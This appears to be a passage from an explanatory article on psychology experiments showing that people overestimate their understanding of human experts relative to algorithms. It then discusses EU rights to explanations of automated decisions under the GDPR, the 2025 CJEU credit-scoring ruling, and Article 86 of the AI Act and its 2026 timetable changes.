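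Each participant read about either the person or the algorithm and rated their understanding of the decision process from 1 (none) to 7 (complete). Half gave the rating straight away, while the other half first had to explain the process in detail, writing "GAP" wherever they couldn't. Psychologists use this task because people who try to explain something often discover that they understand it less well than they thought.

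| Decision-maker | Rating given straight away | Rating given after trying to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Participants who gave a rating straight away thought they understood the person much better than the algorithm. Trying to explain lowered the ratings for both, but more for the person. The gap shrank from 1.39 points to 0.19 for the judge and from 1.52 to 0.33 for the radiologist, but only from 1.77 to 0.80 for the recruiter.

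Bonezzi and colleagues propose that the cause is projection, meaning that people imagine how they would make the decision and assume that another person makes it the same way, but do this less with an algorithm. To test this, they told some of 400 new participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge a prisoner's risk, and told the others that ordinary people find it very hard. Everyone then rated their understanding of the judge or the algorithm before and after trying to explain it. The fall in the rating measures how much they had overestimated their understanding.

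The rating fell by 1.38 points for the judge and 0.72 for the algorithm among participants told that the task was easy. Among those told it was hard, it fell by 0.48 for the judge and 0.91 for the algorithm, a difference that could be due to chance. People's ratings of how well they understood their own way of judging the risk correlated more strongly with their ratings for the judge (0.76) than for the algorithm (0.48).

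These results fit projection, but participants may not have imagined themselves in the judge's role. The information was about how ordinary people perform, and because judges are people, participants could sensibly have treated it as evidence about judges.

A further experiment, again with 400 people, avoids this problem. Some participants first wrote about what made them different from the radiologist or the algorithm. The rating for the radiologist fell by 1.06 points without this exercise and 0.36 with it. The rating for the algorithm fell by 0.51 without it and 0.65 with it. The exercise removed most of the false confidence about the radiologist and had no clear effect on confidence about the algorithm. Bonezzi and colleagues say projection is probably only one of several causes.

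The experiments show that people overrate their understanding of human experts, which undermines one common reason for demanding better explanations from machines. They don't show that judges and algorithms are equally opaque, because nobody measured how either decides. They also don't affect the arguments from responsibility or safety, which would hold even if everyone knew how little they understood judges.

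The participants also weren't experts in the decisions they were rating. A chess trainer who guesses at Gukesh's reasons by projecting their own thinking onto him is probably more accurate, though the trainer may still be too confident.

People may trust experts for reasons that have nothing to do with understanding them. Young (2022) points out that becoming a judge takes many years of competition, which is some evidence of good judgment, in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms*, an article for the British Psychological Society. People could come to trust an algorithm in the same way, through its record of good decisions. Such a record supports confidence in the decision-maker as a whole, but it doesn't explain any one decision.

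### What European law requires

European law gives people some rights to an explanation when a machine is involved, and its wording refers to both the system and the individual decision. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, entitles people subject to certain fully automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Read on its own, this could mean a global explanation of how, for example, a bank's credit-scoring program works for everyone. Recital 71, part of the regulation's introductory text, mentions a right to a local explanation, one "of the decision reached", but Zerilli and colleagues note that recitals aren't binding.

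On 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed the gap between explaining a whole model and explaining a single decision. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court ruled that "the logic involved" means the procedure and principles actually applied to that person's data to reach the particular result, such as a credit profile.

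The company must explain this in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

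After this ruling, the GDPR requires something close to a local explanation, though it may have to include some of the general principles behind the score. The suggestion about different data resembles the car insurance example that Zerilli and colleagues recommend. But because of the word "actually", a plausible reason is not enough. An explanation that predicted the customer's score by citing a factor the program never used would satisfy Zerilli's conditions but probably not the court's.

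Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, creates a separate right to an explanation of individual decisions. A person can ask an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to explain a decision based on the system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must clearly explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's "main elements".

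Article 86 of the AI Act gives a right to a local explanation. The explanation must cover the organisation's whole decision, including any part a human played, so a loan officer who relied on a program's score could not give only the program's reasons. The bank doesn't have to explain how the program treats other customers. If a loan officer made the same decision without AI, Article 86 would not require an explanation, though other laws might. To that extent, the Act applies a double standard.

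It has become less clear when Article 86 of the EU AI Act starts to apply. The Act originally set the date at 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the timetable in July 2026. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that the amendment postpones the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III, which include those used in employment and access to essential services. Another firm, SRD Rechtsanwälte, notes in *Digital Omnibus AI* that the general starting date is still 2 August 2026.

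Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rule that classifies those systems as high-risk is in the postponed part of Chapter III. A bank could therefore argue that it owes no explanation under Article 86 until 2 December 2027. A customer rejected by a fully automated system before then can still rely on the GDPR.
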